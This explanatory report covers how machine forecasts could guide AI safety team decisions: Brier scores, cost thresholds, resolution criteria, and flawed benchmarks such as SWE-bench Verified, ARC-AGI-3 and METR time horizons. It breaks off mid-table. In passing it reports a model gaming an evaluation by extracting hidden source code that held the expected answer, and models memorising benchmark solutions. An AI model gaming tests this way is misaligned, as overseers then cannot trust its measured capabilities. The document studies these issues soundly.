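# Using machine learning to forecast AI developments for technical safety planning

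## What is being proposed and the terms it needs

Forecasting AI developments means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) trace the practice to a poll of people who attended the Dartmouth conference, where AI research began. In a newer form, a machine makes the forecast and an AI safety researcher uses it to decide what to work on. A *machine forecaster* is any statistical model or language-model system that outputs a probability or a range for a future event or quantity.

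Suppose a safety team at an AI company relies on people to review every research project its AI agents carry out. The team suspects that by the end of next year an agent will be able to finish, without help, a machine learning project that would take a skilled person a month. At that point the agents would produce more work than people could read. An automated monitoring system would take two engineers about six months to build. Starting this quarter would mean dropping other work that may matter more, but if the team waits, the system might not be ready when it is needed.

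The team needs a number for one date, and published expectations are not that precise. METR measures what AI agents can do, and its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that developers have already identified the automation of AI research as something to prepare for. It also reports that agents may match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if recent trends hold, which could mean next year or 2034.

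### What a forecast states, and how to score it

A *probabilistic forecast* assigns a probability to an outcome. For example, the team might forecast a 30% chance that by 31 December next year some agent will score at least 80% on a named benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) made up of month-long research tasks. A forecast of a quantity gives a range and the probability that the quantity will fall within it, such as an 80% chance that the best score will be between 45% and 85%. *Resolution criteria* are written rules for determining the outcome afterwards, such as which leaderboard counts and whether a company's own unverified result is accepted.

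Numerical probabilities matter because "probably" can mean 55% or 95%, and a team would staff a project differently in each case. Forecasts can also be conditional. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that gives an event a 60% chance if some other event happens and 25% if it does not. If the other event has a 50% chance, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 42.5%. The two conditional probabilities can be more useful for planning than the overall one, because the team then knows what to watch, such as whether a new training method succeeds.

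Forecasters work in two broad ways. *Statistical forecasting* fits a model to past data and extends it. Its best-known success in AI is a chess forecast. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965 and extended the curve. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. The method works well when there are many past observations and the future behaves like the past.

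*Judgmental forecasting* weighs mixed evidence, such as news, expert opinion, general knowledge and arguments about what has changed. A judgmental forecaster often begins with a reference class, which the textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains as a category of similar historical situations. For example, the forecaster might start from how often scores on a new benchmark have risen from under 20% to over 80% within a year, then adjust for what is special about the present case. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) described judgmental forecasting as relying on scarce human labour and set out to automate it with language models.

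The team could answer its question with statistics or judgment, depending on how much data the benchmark has. If it has two years of scores, fitting a curve is the natural start. If it came out in August and only two models have attempted it, there is too little data to fit a useful curve, and a person or a language model has to judge. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted thought statistical methods were more promising for forecasting AI progress, with judgment as a useful supplement, but they gave that opinion before language models could do the judging.

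To grade a forecaster, one can count how often he or she put more than 50% on what then happened. Forecasting papers often report this figure as accuracy. It discards most of the forecast, since 51% and 99% earn the same credit. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events that a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. But a calibrated forecaster can still be of little use, and a measure called the *Brier score* shows why. It takes the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages the squared difference over all questions:

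Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters answer 20 questions about whether a given capability will arrive within a year, and 7 of the capabilities do. Forecaster A says 35% every time. Forecaster B says 10% on ten of the questions, one of which comes true, and 60% on the other ten, six of which come true. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's Brier score, where lower is better, is (7 × 0.65² + 13 × 0.35²) / 20, or about 0.23. B's ten low forecasts contribute 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90 and the ten high ones 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40, so B scores 3.30 / 20, or about 0.17. B scores better because B separates the likely capabilities from the unlikely ones. A gives every capability the same probability, so A's forecasts can't help a team with two engineers decide which capabilities to assign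 them to.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It does not adjust for how hard the questions are. As Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is not impressive. Scores can be meaningfully compared only when forecasters answer the same questions.

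### Where the proposal comes from

Researchers proposed AI forecasts as a tool for safety researchers before they proposed using language models to make the forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted to reduce uncertainty about AI timelines partly so that people working on safety and governance could "prioritize their own research goals". They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate the items in it. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part, and one of the topics they ranked highest was how to make forecasts guide action. This agenda included machine learning as one of several statistical techniques.

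A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues made the case for machine forecasters as safety work, for a different audience. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, they divided the field into four problems. Robustness, monitoring and alignment concern the AI system itself. The fourth, "systemic safety", concerns the surroundings in which people use it, and includes forecasting (section 5.2). They drew an analogy with the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were dependable but misunderstanding and political turbulence brought the world close to catastrophe several times. Similarly, a reliable AI system would not be safe in the hands of an institution that makes bad decisions in a crisis. They therefore proposed tools for political leaders and for military command and control centres.

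They had two tools in mind. One was a forecaster that would combine more information than people can, work faster, and have no partisan loyalty. Researchers could test it on pivotal historical events, giving it only data from before each event. Testing a forecaster on questions already settled is called a *backtest*, and information about the outcome that reaches the forecaster anyway is called *leakage*. The other tool would suggest questions worth asking and considerations decision-makers had missed. They also warned that leaders might rely on the forecaster too much, or take bigger risks because they had it.

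Section 5.2 does not discuss how a researcher might choose a project, but other sections of the paper contain similar ideas. The section on hidden capabilities lists "quantifying and extrapolating future model capabilities" as a research direction. The section on clarifying human values suggests giving models a historical stream of philosophy papers and having them predict each paper's impact on the literature, to estimate its quality. This is an early proposal to forecast *research impact*, the later effect of a piece of research as measured by a stated proxy. Hendrycks and colleagues did not connect either idea with the forecasting tools for leaders.

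The follow-up work was still meant for leaders and institutions. When Zou and colleagues built Autocast, a dataset of past forecasting-tournament questions, they listed legislatures, regulators, industry associations and company management as eventual users. In a post for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks again focused on political leaders, but added that better forecasts might help in "calibrating AI strategy" and might prevent hasty deployments by AI developers who wrongly believe that a rival is ahead. He rated the area's importance at two points out of three and acknowledged that it would not solve any fundamental problem in AI safety on its own. He also called the area tentative because of possible *capabilities externalities*, which occur when safety research unintentionally makes AI systems more capable in general.

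In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Hendrycks directs, released FiveThirtyNine, a working forecasting bot built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*). When a user types in a question, the bot searches for news and opinion articles, summarises the facts, weighs reasons on each side, corrects for the negativity and sensationalism of news coverage, and outputs a probability. Software built around a language model to search, prompt and combine answers is called a *scaffold*.

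Phan and colleagues proposed a much wider range of uses. Policymakers could consult their forecasting bot through a chatbot. Social media companies could show its probabilities next to posts, and news sites could show them next to stories. Some of their examples are about AI, such as the chance that China steals the weights of OpenAI's models, or that California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becomes law. But the forecasts are meant to give policymakers and the public a better view of public affairs. They reported that the bot matched the crowd of forecasters on the platform Metaculus over 177 questions. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* disputes this claim and several like it. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and discloses the conflict of interest.

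The narrower proposal, in which safety researchers ask a machine questions about benchmarks and research, seems to have no founding paper. The closest is an essay about human forecasters, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. In it, Sempere (2023) complained that AI questions on forecasting platforms served general understanding of the field rather than any particular decision. One of his examples was a Metaculus question on how many papers about language processing would appear over nine years. He suggested asking instead whether specific safety research agendas would succeed, or whether funded safety organisations would be funded again. Earlier statements may well exist. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes researchers who pick out the forecastable questions in their own work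 and hand them to outside forecasters.

Benchmark questions have a separate history. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, commissioned human forecasts of scores on two tests for language models, MATH and MMLU, and reviewed the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The same year, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a long list of questions, which Sempere published in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) with recommendations on who should answer each. Many went to tournaments and others to think tanks. The list includes machine forecasters only as a subject of forecasts, as in a question about when an AI will first score below 0.2 on a Brier-scored quiz. By 2025, safety researchers were fitting curves to benchmark scores themselves. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared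 six statistical methods for predicting how AI agents would score on benchmarks. They worked at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

The proposal combines technology from work meant for governments with questions from work with human forecasters. The combination is practical mostly because of its price. A *superforecaster* is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and Alexander estimates that hiring a team of them costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 in credits to answer his test question, which was whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. A safety team could ask dozens of such questions before a planning meeting.

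### What has to be true for it to work

Forecasts that take little effort to produce help the team only if someone can write the questions, machine learning models can answer them well enough, and the answers change what researchers do.

Writing the questions is harder than it looks. Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI". Even the number of operations a chip performs per dollar is ambiguous, because people disagree on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. For questions that no public source will settle, he proposed a "resolution council" that would judge the answer. He also noticed that questions closer to a real decision may be worse as forecasting questions. The team in the example can write a precise question about a benchmark score, but the score is a stand-in for what the team wants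 to know, which is whether its reviewers will be overwhelmed.

The evidence on the second claim is recent and still changing. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own comparisons, reports that professional forecasters beat individual bots as of May 2026. Alexander, writing two months later and giving more weight to commercial scaffolds, judged the best people and the best bots too close to separate with confidence. The record consists largely of questions about elections, wars and markets, and skill at those may not carry over to questions about AI. Alexander notes that AI experts have in the past outdone superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, which suggests that subject knowledge matters more on these questions than a good general forecasting record.

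A revised forecast changes a decision only if it crosses the probability at which the team would choose differently. If the team would build its monitor at any probability above 20%, a move from 50% to 65% makes no difference, however accurate the forecast is, but a move from 30% to 10% frees two engineers for half a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, advises linking forecasts to strategic choices, and these thresholds are the reason to do so. Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, raises the possibility that choices between alignment strategies depend mostly on whether a strategy is technically plausible, and hardly at all on timelines.

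People may also set a forecast aside when it disappoints them. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. He says his own movement has put its money and energy into this goal. The forecasters gave it 1% and 2.2%. He kept his hopes because he thought such systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He may have been right about the systems. But a safety team that got 2% for its favourite research agenda could dismiss the forecast for the same reason, and would have no quick way to check whether that reason was sound.

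## Choosing a safety decision and writing a question for it

Before asking for a forecast, the team deciding whether to build a monitor should know what it would do in response to each possible answer. That depends on how much work it would take to build the monitor and how much work it would take to repair the damage without one. Building the monitor would take two engineers six months, or one engineer-year. Suppose that if agents start finishing month-long projects and the team has no monitor, it will spend five engineer-years finding and repairing the damage from work that nobody reviewed.

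Let p be the probability that the capability arrives by the date in question. Without the monitor, the expected cost is 10p. With it, the cost is 2 whether or not the capability arrives. Building the monitor therefore has the lower expected cost when 10p > 2, or p > 0.2.

The team's own estimate is p = 0.3. Going without the monitor would cost 3 on average and building it costs 2, so the team builds it. A forecast can save money only if it sometimes justifies not building the monitor.

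### What a forecast is worth

Two hypothetical machine forecasters are both calibrated. One outputs either 60% or 10%, and the other outputs either 50% or 25%. Both average 30%, the same as the team's own estimate.

| Forecast | How often it comes up | Cheaper action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% of the time | build | 2 |
| 10% | 60% of the time | do not build | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |
| 50% | 20% of the time | build | 2 |
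| 25% | 80% of the time | build | 2 |

With the 60/10 forecaster, the expected cost falls from 2 to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. This saves 0.6, or a little under four months of one engineer's time. The 50/25 forecaster saves nothing, because the team builds the monitor either way. With a perfect forecaster, the team would build only in the 30% of cases where the capability arrives, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The most any forecast can save on this decision is therefore 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

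The Brier score doesn't measure this. A calibrated forecaster that outputs 100% about 11% of the time and 21% otherwise has an expected Brier score of about 0.147, slightly better than the 0.150 of the 60/10 forecaster. But it is useless to the team, because both of its forecasts are above the threshold and so lead to the same decision.

The calculation rests on several assumptions. The team knows both costs and can express them in the same unit, and the monitor's cost includes the value of the work the engineers would otherwise have done. The capability always causes the loss if there is no monitor, and the monitor prevents the whole loss. The team decides once, cares only about average cost, and gets the forecast free and in time to act on it. Building the monitor does not affect whether the capability arrives.

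The benefit of using a forecast depends on its calibration. Suppose a forecaster outputs 60% and 10% as often as before, but at random, so that the capability arrives 30% of the time after either output. A team that trusts it skips the monitor after every 10% forecast, which is 60% of the time, with an expected loss of 3 each time. Its average loss is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, compared with 2 if it had no forecast. Skipping the monitor after a 10% forecast reduces the expected loss only if the capability arrives in fewer than 20% of those cases.

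A less effective monitor raises the threshold for building. If the monitor prevents only half the loss, the expected cost of building it is 2 + 5p, so building is worthwhile only when p is above 0.4. At 30%, the team would now choose not to build it. Using the 50/25 forecaster would lower the expected cost slightly, from 3 to 2.9, because a forecast of 50% would justify building.

A very large loss lowers the threshold. If the loss were 1,000, building would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%. Only a forecast below that could change the team's decision, and showing that a forecaster can tell 0.1% from 0.5% would take a thousand or more settled questions. Forecasts are therefore more useful for choosing between defences of moderate cost than for deciding whether to guard against a catastrophe at all.

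### From the decision to an observable event

Since a benchmark score is only a stand-in for overwhelmed reviewers, the team has to judge for itself how closely the two are related.

Suppose the question is whether a benchmark score will pass a certain level, and the forecaster gives this a probability q. The team believes that its reviewers have a 50% chance of being overwhelmed if the score passes the level and a 5% chance if it does not. Then

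p = 0.5q + 0.05(1 − q).

A 60% forecast for the benchmark implies only a 32% chance of the event the team cares about. Setting p to 0.2 gives q = 1/3, so the team should build the monitor when the benchmark forecast is above 33%. If the team's two figures were 40% and 25% instead, it would build the monitor whatever the forecast was, so it would not need to ask the question.

Some questions on Sempere's list for Open Philanthropy are about this link. One is how many years will pass between a model scoring 75% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, and AI doing 45% of coding work by economic value. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, he complains that AI questions are seldom tied to a decision. He contrasts them with the questions of someone deciding whether to found a startup, who can look up how often startups succeed, break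 the path to success into steps, and compare the likely earnings with a salary. But the first questions in Metaculus's AI tournament included the software industry's share of American GDP in late 2030 and the price-performance of graphics chips. Sempere finds the weak connection to decisions curious, because modern forecasting research began as an attempt to improve US intelligence reports, which fed directly into decisions.

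His complaint still applies to the public questions of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites readers to predict benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion, among other things. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. People can use these numbers to follow the field, but a safety team that wants to act on them has to set its own threshold. Companies may be asking better questions in private.

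When no single proxy is good enough, Sempere recommends combining several overlapping questions into an index, an approach from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. He warns that this takes more work and bores the forecasters. A machine forecaster doesn't get bored, so the remaining work is mostly writing and settling the extra questions.

### Four kinds of question

The simplest kind of question is whether a model will reach a certain capability score by a certain date. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it half the time. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so the team could ask: *Will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for any AI model by 31 December 2027?* Human forecasters have answered many questions like this, so the team can compare a machine's forecasts with theirs.

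Questions about a safety benchmark help the team judge whether a defence will work, or whether someone else will supply it. For example, the team could ask, *By 30 June 2027, will any commercially available monitor catch at least 90% of the sabotaged runs in a named set of agent transcripts while flagging at most 1% of the honest ones?* If the answer is probably yes, the team can buy a monitor. The question needs both percentages because a monitor could catch all the sabotage by flagging every run.

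Sempere's list includes a safety question about when adversarial robustness on RobustBench will reach 95%. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand images altered to fool them. The question has unusually careful rules. It resolves to the date when someone builds a model that could reach that score, even if nobody submits the model to the leaderboard. If the maintainers abandon RobustBench, the resolution council makes its best guess. But RobustBench has separate rankings for different image sets and types of attack, and the question does not specify which one to use.

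The team can get closer to its actual problem with a conditional question: *If the developer of our current agent releases a successor by 31 March 2027, will more than 50 projects be waiting for human review on any day in the following 90 days?* The team can settle this from its own records. If the developer releases nothing by that date, the question is void. The team should also ask for the probability of such a backlog without a release, so that it can compare the two. Even then, the release may not be the cause of any difference, because it could coincide with a general expansion of the company's research.

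A further problem arises when the condition is the team's own decision. As Sempere points out, a forecast of high risk may lead people to reduce the risk, and then a forecast conditional on their doing nothing can never resolve. If the team builds its monitor, it won't find out what would have happened without one. An extreme case on his list is how far the United States would fall behind China in computing power for AI training by 2030 if it had capped training runs in 2025. The answer is the difference between a world with the cap and one without it, and only one of them can exist. Sempere labels the question suitable for a tournament, but adds that it seems more meaningful as an estimation exercise.

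For a research-impact question, the team could ask: *By 31 December 2029, will at least two AI companies that did not fund this monitoring method report using it in a published safety report?* Adoption is only a proxy for impact, since a company can report using a method that helps it little. Sempere offers templates that rely on a judge's opinion instead. One is the probability that a named source will judge in hindsight that a research agenda was worth a $10 million investment in 2023. A funder that paid for the agenda would be a poor judge because it has a reason to call the money well spent.

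Sempere rated every question on his list from one to three stars for importance, but the questions closest to a funder's choice are often impossible to settle. For example, one question is whether anyone has predicted a large model's misbehaviour purely from its internal workings, which a resolution council could judge. The next is how much each $10 million spent on research into those workings raises the chance of such a prediction. A funder wants to know this, but nobody will ever observe the answer, because only one level of spending will happen.

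### How resolution failed in 2026

Even a question with a precise number and date can be a poor one if it relies on a flawed benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a code change, which passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left out, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

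About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, so a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. But on 1 September 2026 Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. That score means 15 failures, so the model would have to pass at least 67 of the flawed problems. It could have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them from training, or someone could have since fixed the tests.

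Memorization may partly explain the scores. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included the software release that introduced it. A question about whether any model would reach 90% by September 2026 would have resolved yes on Vals AI's leaderboard, but the team still wouldn't have known how much of the score came from coding skill.

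The score also depends on who runs the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses 484 of the 500 problems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, while OpenAI reported GPT-5's result on 477. Dropping 16 problems makes little difference, but changes to the software around the model can matter much more. Epoch upgraded its software in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. A question written in January with Epoch as its source could have resolved yes because of that upgrade.

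Naming a replacement benchmark in advance would not have reliably solved the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Even sound tests might not measure what the team cares about. METR (2026) had four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review code changes that had passed the tests, and found that the maintainers would have rejected many of the changes. If the monitoring team wants to know how much checking its agents' work will need, whether a reviewer would accept the work is a better outcome to forecast than a test score.

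GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show a different failure, in which one benchmark gives two valid scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model had to select which notes to carry from one move to the next, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%.

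Suppose the question had been whether any model would score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. The answer would be no with the Standard harness and yes with the Provider Adapter. Someone who settled the question from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement would find the 99.9% score from the Provider Adapter. Press reports compared that score with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison.

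In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The right harness for a question depends on the decision. A team that wants to know what its agents will do in practice should choose settings close to the ones it runs them with, which probably means something like the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

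METR (2026) gives three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, depending on how cheating is counted, and endorses none of them. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gives over 270 hours.

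For the team's question about a 160-hour horizon, the first two figures mean no and the last means yes. People had already bet play money on similar questions. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* lets them bet on which range will contain the highest 50% horizon for any model released by the end of August. Sol's 11.3 hours falls in the 8-to-12-hour range, while the other two figures fall in the top range, 24 hours or more. METR's estimate for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least 16 hours", which fits both the 16-to-24-hour range and the top one. METR couldn't be more precise because it has few long tasks. The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

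The measure can also change while a question is open. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its test suite, removed 15 and revised 53 (METR, 2026). Another Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, accepts a new suite if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty, but someone still has to decide what counts as comparable.

### Criteria that allow for these failures

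The following criteria would make the team's question about METR's time horizon much harder to misread. They also narrow it by requiring that customers can use the model.

*Will METR publish, by 31 January 2028, a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for an AI model that paying customers could use by 31 December 2027?*

1. Only estimates on METR's own website count. Developers' announcements and news reports do not.
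2. The figure that counts is METR's central estimate, with cheating attempts scored as failures. If METR writes "at least N hours", the figure is N.
3. If METR replaces its task suite, estimates from the new suite count, provided that METR presents them as continuing the same measure.
4. An estimate does not count if METR describes it as unreliable or not robust.
5. The question resolves yes if any estimate that counts reaches 160 hours. It resolves no if every model released after 30 June 2027 that METR evaluated has an estimate that counts, and all of them are below 160 hours.
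6. In every other case, including one where METR has evaluated no model released after June, three researchers from outside the team decide by 29 February 2028. The team names them, and writes down ten month-long machine learning projects, when it poses the question. The researchers judge whether the best model available to customers on 31 December 2027 could have finished at least five of the projects without help.
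7. If two of the three cannot tell, the question is void.
8. Corrections that METR publishes after 31 January 2028 do not change the answer.

Rule 6 takes the most work, and the team would probably need it, since METR's present suite cannot reliably measure anything close to 160 hours. A trader on a related market, Manifold's *\[ACX 2026\] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, was ready to bet that the question would end without an answer for much the same reason. The panel reintroduces human judgment, but it judges something close to what the team wants to know. If a panel seems like too much work, the team can lower the threshold to a level that METR can measure and accept a weaker proxy.

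Looser wording can leave even the person who wrote a prediction unsure whether it came true. The blog Planned Obsolescence predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August its author had concluded that the prediction was wrong, then looked more closely and found the result more ambiguous.

The team also needs to record the date of each forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute was still surveying its panel in May 2026 when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, so late respondents could know about a result that early ones could not. The team has to decide about its monitor long before the question resolves in February 2028, but the outcome will still help it judge whether to trust the forecaster next time. Questions that resolve within a few months give earlier feedback, but usually on less important events.

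### Having a machine write the questions

Writing such rules for dozens of questions is slow, and FutureSearch has automated much of the work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turned 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, into 1,499 finished questions and resolved them a few months later.

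Language-model agents with web access first drafted one to seven questions from each text, 14,073 in all. Without web search, the models tended to write questions about events whose dates had already changed, or to invent sources for the answers. Other agents added precise resolution criteria. Separate agents then checked whether each question was high-quality, unambiguous and possible for an agent to settle automatically. Only questions with the top rating on all three checks were kept, and about one in nine of the drafts remained after duplicates were removed.

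The system used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve the questions, and added a fourth running on Claude Opus 4.5 when they disagreed, which happened on 131 questions. An expert forecaster then checked a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four mistakes. The system had answered two questions incorrectly and had answered two others that it should have annulled. In all, three of the 100 questions should have been annulled.

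From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulment and that the system settles 4.9% wrongly. The estimates are slightly above the raw 3% and 4% because the calculation initially treats every error rate as equally likely, which amounts to adding one error and one success to the sample, giving (3 + 1)/102 and (4 + 1)/102. With only 100 checks, the true rates could be as high as 8.4% and 9.8%. Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. But a group of outside forecasters reviewed 149 questions and judged 12 ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 trivial or uninteresting.

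These error rates are low enough for comparing forecasters over hundreds of questions. Two wrong answers in 100 would give a perfect forecaster a Brier score of 0.02 instead of 0. A team that cares about one question has more reason to worry, and the errors may be more common on questions about AI. The agents had trouble with pages that load their data only after a click, as many benchmark leaderboards do. They also struggled to establish that something obscure had not happened. When Gemini 3 Pro had to determine whether a government web page had listed any grants during a certain period, it looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the period, and settled the question on that basis.

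The system does not choose the safety decision either. Bosse and colleagues treat relevance to a decision as a secondary quality because it depends on who is deciding. They grouped the finished questions into twelve topics, including court cases, hurricanes and the war in Gaza, but none was AI. They suggest AI development as a subject for later question sets and say conditional questions may be the most promising extension.

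A safety team could give the system planning documents and benchmark reports instead of news articles. The system would then generate many candidate questions about public events, and the team could discard those for which no plausible forecast would change its plans. The team would still have to write the question about its review backlog by hand. That question would fail the system's check for automatic resolution, because an agent searching the web cannot find out how many projects are waiting.

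## How well people have forecast AI benchmarks

Before relying on a machine forecaster, the monitoring team should know how well people do the same job. Since 2021, several groups have compared human forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the actual results. The forecasts were usually too low, though the errors were smaller for 2025. The forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

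### Steinhardt's tournament

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 participants predicted the best score any model would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains contest mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth benchmark, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measures how often an image classifier correctly labels small pictures altered to fool it.

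Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Low pay may have been part of the reason, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought that without this limit his range would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result, but would very probably still have missed the MATH result.

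Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026 with no limit on the range. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%. AI reached that score in 2022.

The size of the MATH error depends on a coincidence, however. The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

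Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* scores them. The best MATH score was 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, a little above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, although they had an extra month and could read his reasoning. Their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated could already be reached by combining the strengths of two existing models. The actual score, from GPT-4, was far outside their range.

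The team behind the winning MATH result had another method that scored about ten points higher, but the rules excluded it because of its training data. If the rules had allowed it, Steinhardt would probably have underestimated the scores on both benchmarks instead of overestimating the one on MATH.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that machine learning researchers became better calibrated over the two years, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence for the researchers' improvement is thin. Steinhardt judged them by informal conversations in the first year, and in the second by written probabilities from different people, who had a small financial incentive to be right. He thinks the extra effort may explain some of the difference.

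### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

Many of those written probabilities came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those 38.

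Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to these results.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
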